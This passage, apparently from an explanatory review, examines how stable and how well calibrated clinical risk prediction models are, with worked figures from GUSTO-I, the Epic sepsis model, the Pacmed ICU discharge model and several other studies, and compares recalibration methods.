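Bootstrapping only reuses patients in the dataset, so it cannot show how a model would vary if the sample had included kinds of patients it lacks. Riley and colleagues warn that bootstrapping may underestimate instability when the sample is small and unrepresentative. Some steps, such as a statistician's choice of a curve after looking at a graph, are hard to automate for each bootstrap sample. MAPE measures distance from the original model's predictions, not from the truth.

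### Heart-attack models of different sizes and kinds

Riley and Collins applied the procedure to GUSTO-I, a trial of clot-dissolving treatments for heart attacks in the early 1990s. Of its 40,830 patients, 2,851 died within 30 days. The researchers predicted these deaths from seven attributes, such as age and low blood pressure, and in some experiments added 20 attributes that were random noise.

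| Patients (deaths) | Method | Average MAPE | Example of an original estimate and its range across rebuilt models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40,830 (2,851) | Logistic regression | 0.0027 | – |
| 300 (21) | Logistic regression | 0.030 | 50%: 10% to 80% |
| 752 (53) | Logistic regression with 20 noise attributes | 0.038 | 30%: 5% to 70% |
| 752 (53) | LASSO with 20 noise attributes | 0.029 | 30%: 10% to 60% |
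| 752 (53) | LASSO | 0.019 | 40%: 20% to 60% |
| 752 (53) | Random forest, default settings | 0.047 | 10%: 0% to 50% |
| 752 (53) | Random forest, trees limited to a depth of 3 | 0.019 | – |
| 752 (53) | The same, with 300 patients set aside for recalibration | 0.045 | – |

Sample size made the largest difference. No patient's MAPE was above about 0.02 in the full dataset, but the highest was 0.17 in the sample of 300. That sample had 21 deaths, so most bootstrap samples drawn from it will have between 12 and 30 by chance, and the software has to estimate seven weights from them.

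The random forest's settings mattered almost as much as its sample size. By default, the software let each tree keep splitting the patients into smaller groups, so a few deaths could determine the estimate for similar patients. Limiting each tree to three successive splits reduced the average MAPE from 0.047 to 0.019, the same as for LASSO. Letting the software choose the settings from the data made the forest even less stable than it was with the defaults, because the chosen settings varied between samples.

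The last row of the table shows that recalibration can make individual estimates less reliable when there are too few data to both build and recalibrate a model. Random forests are often miscalibrated, so developers may set aside some patients' data for recalibration. Here, this left only 452 patients for building the forest and 300 for recalibrating it, and the average MAPE more than doubled.

Instability also differed between women and men. The LASSO model built on 752 patients had an average MAPE of 0.027 for women and 0.017 for men. Riley and Collins suggest that this is because women had somewhat higher estimated risks, which tend to vary more. They do not consider the gap large enough to call the model unfair. A larger gap could arise if one group had few patients in the development data.

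### The same data with another random seed

Retraining a model on the same patients can produce a different model. Neural networks, for example, start from random weights and adjust them using small random batches of patients. A number called the seed determines these random choices, and developers usually pick it arbitrarily.

*Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (Lopez-Martinez, Yakubovich and colleagues, 2022) studied the effect of the random seed on the realistic task of choosing the patients at highest risk of an emergency admission so that a care manager could contact them. The researchers trained ten networks on Stanford's health records for about 1.6 million people, changing only the seed. The networks had almost the same AUROC but produced different lists of high-risk patients.

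The overlap between two lists was measured as the number of patients on both divided by the number on at least one. For example, two lists of 100 patients that share 80 names score 80/120, or 0.67. The networks' lists overlapped less than those from logistic regression in every task, and short lists overlapped least. In lists of 30 patients, the gender balance varied by about 10 percentage points, or three patients, between networks. The networks disagreed most on diabetes admissions, for which they had only 701 positive examples. Two networks ranked roughly 21% of pairs of patients in opposite orders, compared with 5% for two logistic regressions.

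Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, compared the effect of seeds with the effect of new samples. They built each model 100 times on new samples, then 100 times on one fixed sample with different seeds, and tested all the models on the same 10,000 patients. They used two measures:

- **Interval width** is the distance between the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of a patient's 100 estimates.
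- **Decision flip rate** is the proportion of pairs of models that put the patient on opposite sides of the threshold. If 20 of 100 models put a patient below it and 80 above, 1,600 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, so the rate is 32%.

In the simulation, three of five attributes affected the outcome. The next table gives interval widths, in percentage points, for patients whose true risk was between 40% and 50%, close to the threshold of about 53%.

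| Model (number of weights) | 500 patients, new samples | 500 patients, new seeds | 5,000 patients, new samples | 5,000 patients, new seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, exact fitting (6) | 26.0 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Logistic regression, random batches (6) | 24.0 | 8.3 | 11.4 | 10.5 |
| Logistic regression with curves and interactions (21) | 40.7 | 0 | 13.0 | 0 |
| Network with one hidden layer (281) | 38.9 | 10.7 | 12.8 | 6.9 |
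| Network with two hidden layers (33,841) | 49.1 | 13.7 | 15.4 | 9.3 |

Miller and Blume conclude that for very flexible models, seeds can cause about as much variation as new samples, but their results do not support this for small datasets. With 500 patients, the two-layer network had a width of 13.7 points and a flip rate of 6% with new seeds, compared with 49.1 points and 40% with new samples. With 5,000 patients, the widths were closer, at 9.3 points with new seeds and 15.4 with new samples, because the larger sample reduced the variation between samples much more than the variation between seeds.

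The gap is larger when we compare variances, which add across independent sources and are roughly proportional to the square of the width. If the models built on new samples also had new seeds, seeds account for about 8% of the two-layer network's variance at 500 patients and 36% at 5,000.

The closest match in the table is a logistic regression with six weights, at 10.5 and 11.4 points. This model is inflexible, and its fitting problem has a single best solution, which the exact method finds every time. The variation must therefore come from the random fitting method, which probably stopped before reaching that solution. A developer could remove the variation with no drawback by using the exact method.

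Accuracy did not reflect these differences, since it was between 72% and 74% for every model with 500 patients. The average log-loss, a score that penalises confident wrong estimates, was slightly more informative, because the narrower a model's intervals were, the better its log-loss was. But the differences in log-loss were so small that nobody could have inferred a 49-point range from a value of 0.536 instead of 0.520.

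When the experiment was repeated on GUSTO-I, the networks' predictions again varied more than those of logistic regression. The widest intervals were for high-risk patients, far above the threshold of about 7%, and therefore much of this variation did not change any decision.

### Other methods and other hospitals

A patient's estimated risk can also depend on which method the team chose. In the thrombosis study by Yusufujiang and colleagues, logistic regression estimated one patient's risk at 36%, a neural network at 37% and a random forest at 3%. The sample of 6,087 was far above the calculated minimum of 266, so this disagreement was not simply due to a small sample.

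Some of the disagreement came from models that were clearly worse. The random forest and the support vector machine were visibly miscalibrated even on the data used to build them. The neural network flagged only 82% of the patients with a thrombosis at the 2% threshold, compared with 98% for logistic regression, even though Yusufujiang and colleagues describe its calibration as good. About 5% of the patients it placed below the threshold had a thrombosis; with a well-calibrated model, fewer than 2% would. The network therefore underestimated risk in the range that mattered most for decisions, and a calibration plot running from 0 to 100% could easily hide an error of this size.

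Barreñada and colleagues varied more of the process in their ovarian cancer models. They combined 33 ways of building the model, six ways of defining or completing the data and three hospitals, and built a model with each of the 594 combinations on 100 samples. When only the sample varied, the average 95% range of a patient's predicted risk fell from 22 percentage points with 400 development patients to 4 points with 10,000. When everything varied, the range was still 39 points with 10,000 patients. At the usual 10% risk threshold, an average of 11% of the models then disagreed with the majority about a patient, compared with 12% with 400 patients.

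So a bootstrap on one dataset can give a narrow range that omits most of the uncertainty. But the 39 points are not a fair measure of how unreliable a carefully built model is. All the test patients came from Leuven, and a doctor there has good reason to prefer a model built on Leuven patients to one built on patients from Rome or Malmö. Some of the 33 methods are also better than others. The figure is more relevant to a doctor who finds a published model and knows little about how its developers chose the patients and the method.

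### How instability becomes miscalibration

An unstable average predicted risk causes miscalibration. If the true average risk is 50% and one sample happens to produce a model whose predictions average 42%, 19% more outcomes will occur than the model predicts.

Instability in individual estimates also makes them too extreme. Suppose a model for Riley and Collins's simulated population gives the one useful attribute its correct weight, but also gives each of the ten noise attributes a weight of 0.3 or −0.3. The true log-odds have a variance of 4, and the noise adds an error with a variance of 10 × 0.3² = 0.9. New patients with high estimates will tend to be those whose estimates the noise has raised. On average, their true log-odds are only 4/(4 + 0.9), or 82%, of the estimated log-odds. About 81% of patients with an estimate of 88% would have the outcome, as would about 19% of those with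 an estimate of 12%.

A model rebuilt on another sample would have different noise weights and give each patient a different estimate, but its estimates would also be too extreme. An ordinary calibration check on the development data would not reveal this, but developers could see it by plotting the rebuilt models' calibration curves on those data. In GUSTO-I, these curves nearly coincided for the full dataset and spread widely for the small samples.

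Recalibration on new patients could correct the average pattern by shrinking all the log-odds. It would not remove the noise weights, so patients with the same true risk would still receive different estimates.

### What sample-size formulas secure

Developers can calculate a minimum sample size in advance. One criterion is that the overall risk should be accurate to within 5 percentage points. For an outcome that affects half of patients, this takes (1.96/0.05)² × 0.5 × 0.5, or 385 patients. A second criterion limits overfitting:

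n = k / [(S − 1) × ln(1 − R²/S)]

Here k is the number of weights, R² is the Cox–Snell measure of how much of the variation in outcomes the model will explain, and S is the factor by which the weights will need shrinking. The usual target for S is 0.9. For GUSTO-I, with seven weights and an R² of 0.08, the formula gives 752 patients, the sample size used in the table. Including the 20 noise attributes would increase this to about 2,900.

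Riley and Collins say these minimums target the first two levels of stability, the average and the distribution, and not necessarily subgroups or individuals. Their LASSO model on 752 patients met the minimums, yet a patient with an estimate of 40% could have received anything from 20% to 60%. In the simulation, calibration curves became fairly stable at 385 patients, but individual estimates still varied greatly.

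The formulas also assume regression. *Clinical prediction models using machine learning in oncology* notes that other machine-learning methods typically need larger datasets and that their requirements are harder to determine. For example, 752 patients were enough for LASSO by the usual criteria, but with that many patients the random forest with default settings had an average MAPE of 0.047.

### When instability is harmless

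Barreñada and colleagues object that doctors need good decisions, not reproducible numbers. In their view, it may not matter that two rebuilt models give different estimates if both would lead to the same treatment, or to equally good results across all patients.

Riley and Collins accept unstable estimates when they are far from the threshold, such as 60% or 90% for recurrent blood clots, where the thresholds under discussion lie between about 3% and 20%. Even when the treatment decision changes, the harm may be small. At a threshold of 10%, leaving a patient with an 11% risk untreated is equivalent to losing (0.11 − 0.10)/0.90, or about 0.01, true positives, compared with 0.22 for a patient with a 30% risk. In Miller and Blume's simulation, most changed decisions affected patients near the threshold, where a wrong decision does little harm.

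However, small samples can also change decisions for patients who are not near the threshold. Riley and colleagues found that, for the GUSTO-I model built on 500 patients, some patients with an estimated risk of 20% had a 15% to 20% chance of falling below a 10% threshold in a rebuilt model. Developers also cannot assume that rebuilt models will perform equally well on average. For the model built on 300 patients, the net benefit of the rebuilt models was above zero at thresholds up to 20%, but ranged from below zero to above zero at thresholds between 30% and 50%, so the developers could not tell whether their model was better than treating nobody at those higher thresholds.

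Miller and Blume also argue that it is unfair for a patient's treatment to depend on an arbitrary seed. This is less serious for a finished model, because it gives two patients with identical records the same estimate. It matters more if a hospital retrains its model regularly, because a patient's estimate could then rise or fall without any change in their health. It also matters when a hospital uses the model to allocate something scarce, such as a care manager's time, because giving one patient a place means excluding another.

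As with miscalibration, the objection is weakest when doctors tell patients their predicted risk, since patients may rely on it for more than choosing a treatment.

A second objection is that nobody has established how much instability is too much. Lopez-Martinez and colleagues decline to say whether any of their models is stable enough, because that depends on how the model will be used. Riley and colleagues mention an average MAPE below 0.02 as a possible target when planning a sample, but this is a poor threshold for judging stability, because the LASSO model with the range of 20% to 60% met it with an average MAPE of 0.019.

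Models can be compared on stability even without a universal limit on instability. If two models have similar discrimination and net benefit, Riley and colleagues recommend the more stable one. A team can also set its own limit before it builds the model, based on its decision threshold, though both the limit and the threshold are judgements. For example, it could require that fewer than 5% of patients have a classification instability index above 10%.

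### Making estimates more stable

Using more data is the most reliable way to reduce variation between samples. Researchers who cannot recruit enough patients can pool data from several studies. If they can do neither, Riley and colleagues say it may not be sensible to develop the model, unless they can borrow information from elsewhere or find a more stable method.

Simpler models also help. In the examples above, developers could have reduced instability by leaving out attributes unlikely to improve predictions, limiting the depth of trees, fixing settings in advance or using an exact fitting method. Penalties such as LASSO's are less effective than many developers hope, because the software must estimate the size of the penalty from the same small sample. With 20 noise attributes, LASSO reduced the average MAPE only from 0.038 to 0.029. However, when the true relationships are complicated,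 a model that ignores them will be consistently wrong.

Lopez-Martinez and colleagues built an ensemble by averaging the estimates of ten networks with different seeds, and repeated this ten times. The ensembles agreed with one another better than single networks or logistic regressions did, and the AUROC stayed at 0.911. The variation in gender balance in lists of 30 patients fell from 10 percentage points to 5.

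Averaging ten networks trained with different random seeds cannot remove variation between samples, because all ten are trained on the same patients. With Miller and Blume's figures and the same assumptions as before, averaging ten two-layer networks would narrow the 95% range from 15 points to about 13 with 5,000 patients, and from 49 to about 47 with 500. Averaging models trained on different bootstrap samples can reduce variation more, but a random forest already does this, and the default forest was the least stable model in the GUSTO-I table.

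Matijevic and Yau (2026), in *Bootstrapping-based Regularisation for Reducing Individual Prediction Instability in Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, tried to make a single neural network as stable as an ensemble. They built 200 networks on bootstrap samples, then trained a final network on the original data with a penalty for differing from the bootstrap networks' estimates. The next table gives the average distance between each model's estimates and the median bootstrap estimate, which is a different quantity from MAPE.

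| Dataset | Standard network | Penalised network |
|---|---|---|
| GUSTO-I (heart attack) | 0.059 | 0.019 |
| Framingham (heart disease) | 0.088 | 0.057 |
| SUPPORT (seriously ill patients) | 0.092 | 0.071 |

The AUROC was practically unchanged. But these results don't show that the method makes a model more stable. The penalty is smaller when a model is closer to the bootstrap networks, so an improvement on this measure is almost guaranteed. A proper test would repeat the whole procedure on new samples and compare the final networks, which Matijevic and Yau did not do. In GUSTO-I, 87% of the standard network's estimates differed significantly from the bootstrap median, compared with the roughly 5% expected if it were a typical member of the bootstrap distribution. The standard network probably differed systematically from the bootstrap networks, and part of the improvement may come from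 correcting that.

They argue that ordinary ensembles, which were even closer to the median, are harder to interpret because the member networks use the attributes differently. In the Framingham data, blood pressure was the most important attribute in one network and among the least important in others. However, the SHAP values of an average of models are the averages of the members' SHAP values, so an ensemble also has a single explanation. The disagreement between members helps readers judge how far to trust that explanation, and it isn't visible in a single network.

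Finally, developers can leave the instability in place and report it. Riley and colleagues (2025) recommend that models provide an interval or a full distribution with each estimate. For one heart-attack patient, a model built on 500 patients estimated a risk of 24% with an interval from 8% to 58%, which is too wide for a doctor to rely on the estimate. Riley and Collins prefer the name "stability interval" because "confidence interval" suggests that the interval probably contains the patient's true risk.

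*Effective sample size* (2023) expresses the uncertainty of an estimate as the number of similar patients on whom it is effectively based. For an estimated probability p, this number is p(1 − p) divided by the variance of the estimate. The 59% estimate from the brain injury model CRASH has a 95% interval from 48% to 69%, so it is about as precise as an average over 80 similar patients. Barreñada and colleagues suggest that a model could withhold estimates based on fewer than ten patients. That rule would be lenient, since an estimate of 20% based on ten patients has a standard error of 13 percentage points.

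Uncertainty can change the recommended action. Riley and colleagues describe a man who would choose a prostate biopsy if his risk of cancer were at least 5%. The model's equation gives him 5.1%, but the average over bootstrap models is 4.7%, which favours no biopsy. Because both estimates are so close to his threshold, neither choice would be much worse than the other. The uncertainty interval is more useful to a man with an estimate of 0.5% and an interval from 0.1% to 10%. If he were 85 and in poor health, he might reasonably decline a biopsy whatever his true risk, while a healthy man of 40 with the same interval might want another test first.

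Whether patients should see these intervals is less clear. Members of patient groups told Riley and colleagues that they would generally want to, and one called it "ethically mandatory" to make patients aware of the uncertainty. Guidance on decision aids recommends caution because uncertainty can distress people and is hard to understand. Riley and colleagues therefore want the information to be available for every model, but let doctors decide when to discuss it. This requires developers to release more than an equation, such as the full set of bootstrap models. Without that, a hospital can only use the confidence band around a calibration curve from its own patients, which gives everyone with the same estimate the same interval, however unusual their attributes.

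## Calibration in new hospitals and over time

Rebuilding a model shows how much its estimates depend on the sample of patients used to build it. A hospital that adopts a finished model has another problem, because its patients may have the outcome more or less often than the model estimates, and the difference can change from year to year.

### A Dutch discharge model in a second hospital

Pacmed Critical is a commercial tool that helps doctors decide when a patient can leave intensive care for an ordinary ward. It estimates the risk that the patient will die or return to intensive care within seven days of discharge, using gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees. Its developers built it on records from a university hospital in Amsterdam, where its AUROC was 0.78. *Predicting Readmission or Death After Discharge From the ICU* (de Hond, Kant and colleagues, 2023)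 tested it at the university hospital in Leiden. Of the 10,052 admissions studied there from 2011 to 2019, 577 (5.7%) were followed by death or a return to intensive care within the seven days.

Patients in the two hospitals were similar in age, body mass index and use of drugs to support blood pressure, but the AUROC for Leiden's admissions in 2018 and 2019 was only 0.72. The researchers then retrained the model on Leiden data, adding attributes such as the patient's medical specialty. The table gives results for the same two years, after recalibration with isotonic regression.

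| Model | AUROC | Calibration intercept (95% interval) | Calibration slope (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Amsterdam model | 0.72 | −0.09 (−0.30 to 0.12) | 1.00 (0.72 to 1.28) |
| Retrained on 2011–2015 | 0.79 | 0.07 (−0.14 to 0.29) | 0.95 (0.73 to 1.17) |
| Retrained on 2011–2017 | 0.79 | 0.00 (−0.22 to 0.21) | 1.02 (0.78 to 1.26) |
| Retrained on all years, cross-validated | 0.79 | −0.03 (−0.24 to 0.19) | 0.99 (0.77 to 1.21) |

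Retraining improved the ranking of patients but did not by itself produce good calibration. Before recalibration, the retrained models' estimates were too extreme and too low overall. Recalibration reduced a grouped measure of calibration error from 0.02 to 0.01. The intervals for the calibration slope are still wide, so moderate errors in the spread of the estimates may remain.

At a threshold of 10%, the net benefit was 0.015 for the final retrained model and about 0.010 for the original. The difference is equivalent to identifying one more patient in danger for every 200 discharges, with no extra unnecessary stays in intensive care. Both models had been recalibrated, so the gain comes from retraining, and the comparison does not measure how much recalibration alone improved decisions. The final model ranked surgical patients, who made up 79% of admissions, much better than internal medicine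 patients, with AUROCs of 0.79 and 0.62.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a sepsis model from the records company Epic before outsiders had tested it thoroughly. In 2021, researchers in Michigan published a test of version 1 on 38,455 hospitalisations, 7% of them with sepsis. The AUROC was 0.63, while the company's fact sheet gave 0.76 to 0.83, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds*. The model was also poorly calibrated. It raised alerts for 18% of the hospitalised patients and still missed 67% of those with sepsis. In published tests of version 1, the AUROC ranged from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so in at least one test the model ranked patients worse than chance.

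Epic released version 2 of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It uses gradient boosting, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1 on the same visits.

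Wong and colleagues drew calibration plots for each health system, but in their article they discuss ranking and alerts instead. The article's figures allow a rough check of calibration. The model produces a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, and for each system the researchers found the cutoff score that would flag 60% of sepsis patients.

| Health system | AUROC | Score that flags 60% of sepsis patients | Proportion of scores at or above it that preceded sepsis during the stay |
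|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 0.90 | 37 | 14% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 0.92 | 35 | 24% |

At Emory, sepsis followed only 14% of the scores of 37 or more. It would have followed at least 37% of them if the scores were calibrated percentages. Counting each patient once raises the 14% to 25%, which is still too low. The scores were too high by this standard in all four systems, even after local fine-tuning, and the error would be larger if the score were meant to give the risk for the next few hours. Doctors should therefore use the score to rank patients, not as a probability.

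Even with better ranking, staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case of sepsis beginning within the next 12 hours.

### The same hospitals in later years

Calibration can also drift in a hospital that supplied the development data. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024), Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues studied models for acute kidney injury, delirium and sepsis in two German hospitals with over 180,000 cases each. Most of the researchers worked for the company that developed the models. They trained a separate model for each condition and hospital on data from earlier years, then ran it on later records up to 2021 to simulate how it would have performed in use.

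No model's AUROC changed significantly between years. The calibration curves for sepsis and delirium did shift at the community hospital, moving away from the diagonal at higher estimated risks, and the sepsis curve shifted slightly at the other hospital, a heart and diabetes centre. The kidney injury curves stayed stable. At the community hospital, the simulated alerts became more frequent for all three conditions:

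| Condition | AUROC, 2018 and 2021 | Patients with the condition | Patients with an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury | 0.905 and 0.907 | 14.6% and 17.6% | 22.4% and 26.6% |
| Delirium | 0.976 and 0.962 | 2.2% and 2.6% | 10.8% and 15.4% |
| Sepsis | 0.963 and 0.956 | 1.7% and 1.7% | 11.9% and 17.2% |

The researchers found no significant difference in net benefit between years and concluded that the models had remained useful. For sepsis, this result depends heavily on the low threshold of 2.67%, at which an unnecessary alert counts as 1/36 as bad as a missed case. Five more unnecessary alerts per 100 patients therefore reduce net benefit by only about 0.0015, out of a maximum of 0.017. But staff would have had to answer 45% more sepsis alerts, with no increase in sepsis. The researchers chose the threshold to balance two error rates, not by weighing harms, so it may not reflect the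 harm an unnecessary alert would do on a ward.

Dong, Sinha and colleagues found much smaller changes in calibration in most of their models in *Performance Drift in Machine Learning Models for Cardiac Surgery Risk Prediction*. They used records of 227,087 heart operations in 42 UK hospitals, where 2.76% of the patients died in hospital after surgery. They trained five models on operations from 2012 to 2016 and tracked their performance monthly from January 2017 to March 2019. The support vector machine was poorly calibrated throughout, with an ECE of about 0.23. The other four models started with an ECE of about 0.01.

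The fitted trend in the neural network's monthly ECE started at about 0.9 percentage points and rose by only 0.14 points over the 27 months. Logistic regression's ECE did not change significantly. The neural network's ranking deteriorated more than its calibration, with its fitted AUROC falling from 0.83 to about 0.79. The random forest's fell by only 0.01. Some of the sharpest drops in overall performance coincided with sudden changes in the proportion of urgent operations. The researchers did not try recalibration.

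They also report that EuroSCORE II, an established model for the same patients, had an ECE of 0.36, worse than all five new models. This figure cannot be right if their other data are correct. ECE can never exceed the sum of the average estimate and the observed death rate. EuroSCORE II's average estimate for these patients was about 3%, close to the observed rate, so its ECE could be at most about 0.06. The comparison is therefore not good evidence against EuroSCORE II.

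### Why calibration changes

The simplest cause is a change in how common the outcome is. If the proportion of patients with the outcome goes from π₀ to π₁, but patients with and without it otherwise look the same as before, the correct log-odds change by the same amount for everyone:

log[π₁/(1 − π₁)] − log[π₀/(1 − π₀)]

The German models are an example. For each patient with sepsis in the training data, their developers kept only five without it, so 17% of the training patients had sepsis, compared with 1.5% of patients at the community hospital. The formula implies that the raw odds would be about 13 times too high. The raw estimates were too high, and the researchers recalibrated them before comparing the years.

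A change in case mix can have a similar effect even if each kind of patient has the same risk as before. In the earlier example, a model gave everyone an estimate of 20%, although the risk was 30% for smokers and 10% for non-smokers. It was calibrated where half the patients smoked. In a hospital where 80% smoke, 26% of patients would have the outcome. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that version 1 performed worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several conditions.

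Hospitals also measure things differently. Leiden and Amsterdam, for example, differed in how often staff recorded Glasgow Coma Scale scores and in the typical level of troponin, a blood marker of heart damage. How hospitals record the outcome matters just as much. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers behind the 2021 test criticised Epic for defining sepsis by billing codes alone. Version 2 uses a clinical definition, according to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues suspect a similar cause for the drift in Germany, where they identified sepsis and delirium from discharge codes but kidney injury from clinical criteria based on laboratory values. They ruled out two other explanations, because neither shrinking the kidney dataset nor making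 kidney injury rarer in it produced a shift.

A model can appear miscalibrated because its predictions lead to effective treatment. Suppose 100 patients each have an estimated risk of 30%, which would be correct if nobody intervened. If the model's alerts lead to treatment that halves their risk, about 15 will have the outcome, and the model will appear to overestimate risk. Recalibrating it to 15% could put similar patients below the decision threshold, so that they miss the treatment that lowered the risk.

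For sepsis, the effect can be the opposite. The definition Wong and colleagues used requires doctors to have ordered cultures and antibiotics, and an alert may prompt them to order both, which would make some false alarms look correct. The proportion of patients with sepsis did not change after version 2 arrived, which makes a large effect less likely. But all four systems had already been using version 1 alerts, so the study cannot show what the rate would have been without alerts.

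### Four repairs and the data they need

Recalibration methods differ in how much of the model they change, and therefore in how much they have to learn from local patients.

| Repair | What it changes | What the local data must determine |
|---|---|---|
| Intercept update | Adds the same number to every patient's log-odds | One number |
| Logistic recalibration | Replaces the log-odds L with a + bL | Two numbers |
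| Isotonic regression | Replaces estimates with a stepped curve that never falls | The position and height of every step |
| Full refit | Fits all the weights or trees again | As much as a new model |

An intercept update is the right repair when only the outcome's frequency has changed. The standard error of the added number is about 1/√T, where T is the sum of p(1 − p) over the local patients. With 2,000 patients and 100 outcomes, T is at most 95, so the standard error is at least 0.10. An updated estimate of 10% would then have a 95% interval from about 8% to 12%, even if the model had no other errors.

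Logistic recalibration also corrects estimates that are too extreme or too moderate. Machine-learning researchers call much the same method Platt scaling and often apply it to a model's raw score instead of its log-odds. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues chose Platt scaling because sepsis and delirium were rare and they considered it more suitable for small datasets. However, it can only produce one shape of curve.

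Isotonic regression can follow a bend in the calibration curve. The software sorts patients by estimated risk and merges neighbouring groups wherever the observed proportion with the outcome would fall as the estimate rises. Because the method is so flexible, a few patients can determine the ends of the curve. If the ten patients with the highest estimates all had the outcome, everyone with a similar estimate would get a recalibrated risk of 100%.

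None of these three methods can improve the ranking of patients, and isotonic regression may create ties. If the AUROC has fallen too, as in Leiden, the hospital has to consider a full refit. A refit requires enough data to develop a model, a team that can prepare the data, and access to the original procedure. Leiden had all three, and five years of its data were enough to raise the AUROC to 0.79. A small hospital with a commercial model will usually have to settle for an intercept update or logistic recalibration.

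### Judging whether a repair worked

The wrong performance measure can make successful recalibration look like a failure. Van Calster and colleagues applied logistic recalibration to ADNEX, which had underestimated the risk of ovarian cancer in 894 women, and compared the results at the usual 10% threshold. Higher values are better for every measure in the table, including log-likelihood, R² and net benefit.

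| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Log-likelihood | −370 | −337 |
| Nagelkerke R² | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Net benefit | 0.443 | 0.444 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Youden index | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| F1 score | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | 0.63 | 0.48 |

The first four measures are proper, and they improved or stayed the same. The last four are improper at this threshold, and all of them got worse.

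The Youden index fell for the same reason as classification accuracy. The true-positive rate rose from 95.4% to 98.4%, but the share of women with benign tumours whom the model left unflagged fell from 64.3% to 41.5%, and the index gives a percentage point of each rate equal weight. A hospital that judged the repair by this index would reject it and continue to give women risk estimates that were too low.

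Van Calster and colleagues fitted and tested the recalibration on the same women, so the recalibrated model looks better calibrated than it would on new patients. The difference is probably small, because they estimated only two numbers from 894 women. It could be much larger for isotonic regression, so a hospital using that method should test it on patients it did not use to fit the curve.

### Calibration curves for many hospitals

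A calibration curve that pools patients from several hospitals may not be accurate for any single hospital. Suppose two hospitals have equal numbers of patients with an estimated risk of 20%, and 10% of these patients have the outcome in the first hospital and 30% in the second. The pooled curve lies on the diagonal at 20%, but the model overestimates risk in the first hospital and underestimates it in the second.

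*Clustered Flexible Calibration Plots For Binary Outcomes Using Random Effects Modeling* develops three ways to show differences in calibration between hospitals. The researchers applied them to ADNEX estimates for 2,489 patients in 17 hospitals. After they merged the smallest hospitals, each centre had between 38 and 360 patients, and the proportion with cancer ranged from 16% to 72%.

One method divides each hospital's patients into ten groups by estimated risk and pools the corresponding groups across hospitals. Another draws a smooth curve for each hospital, then averages the heights of the curves at 100 points, giving more weight to the more precise curves. The third fits a single statistical model to all the hospitals to estimate an average curve and how far each hospital departs from it. This pulls the curves of small hospitals towards the average, because their data are too sparse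 to be reliable.

All three methods can produce both a confidence interval and a prediction interval. The confidence interval gives the uncertainty about the average hospital. A hospital considering the model needs the prediction interval, which gives the range in which a new hospital's curve is likely to lie. Suppose the model is correct on average, but hospitals differ in their log-odds with a standard deviation of 0.5. Among patients with an estimate of 10%, the real proportion would be between 4% and 23% in 95% of hospitals. Data from hundreds of hospitals could make the confidence interval very narrow, but the prediction interval would still be that wide.

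In simulations, the 95% prediction intervals contained the true hospital curves 95% of the time on average when the researchers smoothed each hospital's curve with splines, but only 83% of the time with loess. All the methods did worse at extreme risks, and the intervals tended to be too narrow. The researchers recommend the averaging method with splines for the average curve and its prediction interval, and the single model for individual hospitals' curves. They advise against writing that a model "was well calibrated" based on an average curve. Their description of ADNEX is unclear, since they write in one place that its estimates were too low and in another that they were too high.

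### A stress test on 97 patients

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (Eniolade, 2026) shows that calibration can fail badly on unfamiliar data. Eniolade trained five kinds of model to detect chronic kidney disease on a public dataset of 400 patients in India, 62.5% of whom had the disease. On 61 test patients from that dataset, every model had an AUROC of 1.00, and the best version of each had an ECE of 0.022 or less.

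Eniolade then applied the models to 97 of the 100 patients in a Boston hospital's demonstration dataset, which exists for software development and teaching. Only 23 of the 97 had kidney disease. Seven of the 24 attributes were missing for every patient, so Eniolade filled them with typical values from the Indian data. The AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.58, and the ECE rose to between 0.68 and 0.76.

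Eniolade considers the difference in prevalence the most direct cause, but that difference cannot explain errors this large. A model that gave everyone the Indian average of 62.5% would have an ECE of 0.39. When 24% of patients are ill, a model can reach 0.76 only by giving practically everyone an estimate near 100%. The missing attributes, or others that meant different things in the two datasets, are more likely explanations.

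The low AUROC is also suspicious. Eniolade defined kidney disease in the Boston patients by their creatinine levels, and creatinine was one of the models' inputs, so a model that weighted it properly should have ranked the patients well. Part of the problem may be isotonic regression, which Eniolade fitted on 60 patients whom the models could separate almost perfectly. Isotonic regression can then turn nearly every estimate into 0% or 100%, erasing the differences between patients. But the one model without isotonic regression did just as badly, so this is not the whole explanation.

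The experiment proves by counterexample that excellent calibration on one dataset does not guarantee good calibration on another. It cannot show how much calibration usually deteriorates in a new hospital, or which kind of model deteriorates least. Eniolade acknowledges these limits and presents the results as a stress test, not an external validation.

### Calibration belongs to a model in a place

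Whether 12 in 100 patients with an estimated risk of 12% have the outcome depends on who comes to the hospital, what staff measure and how they treat patients, none of which the model's formula determines. Calibration is therefore a property of a model in a particular place and period, and a good result elsewhere, or from three years ago, is only indirect evidence. Few hospitals have direct evidence. A review of external validations of Epic's prediction tools up to August 2025 found 22 studies covering 34 sites, TechTarget reports, while version 2 of the sepsis model alone was running in 731 hospitals.

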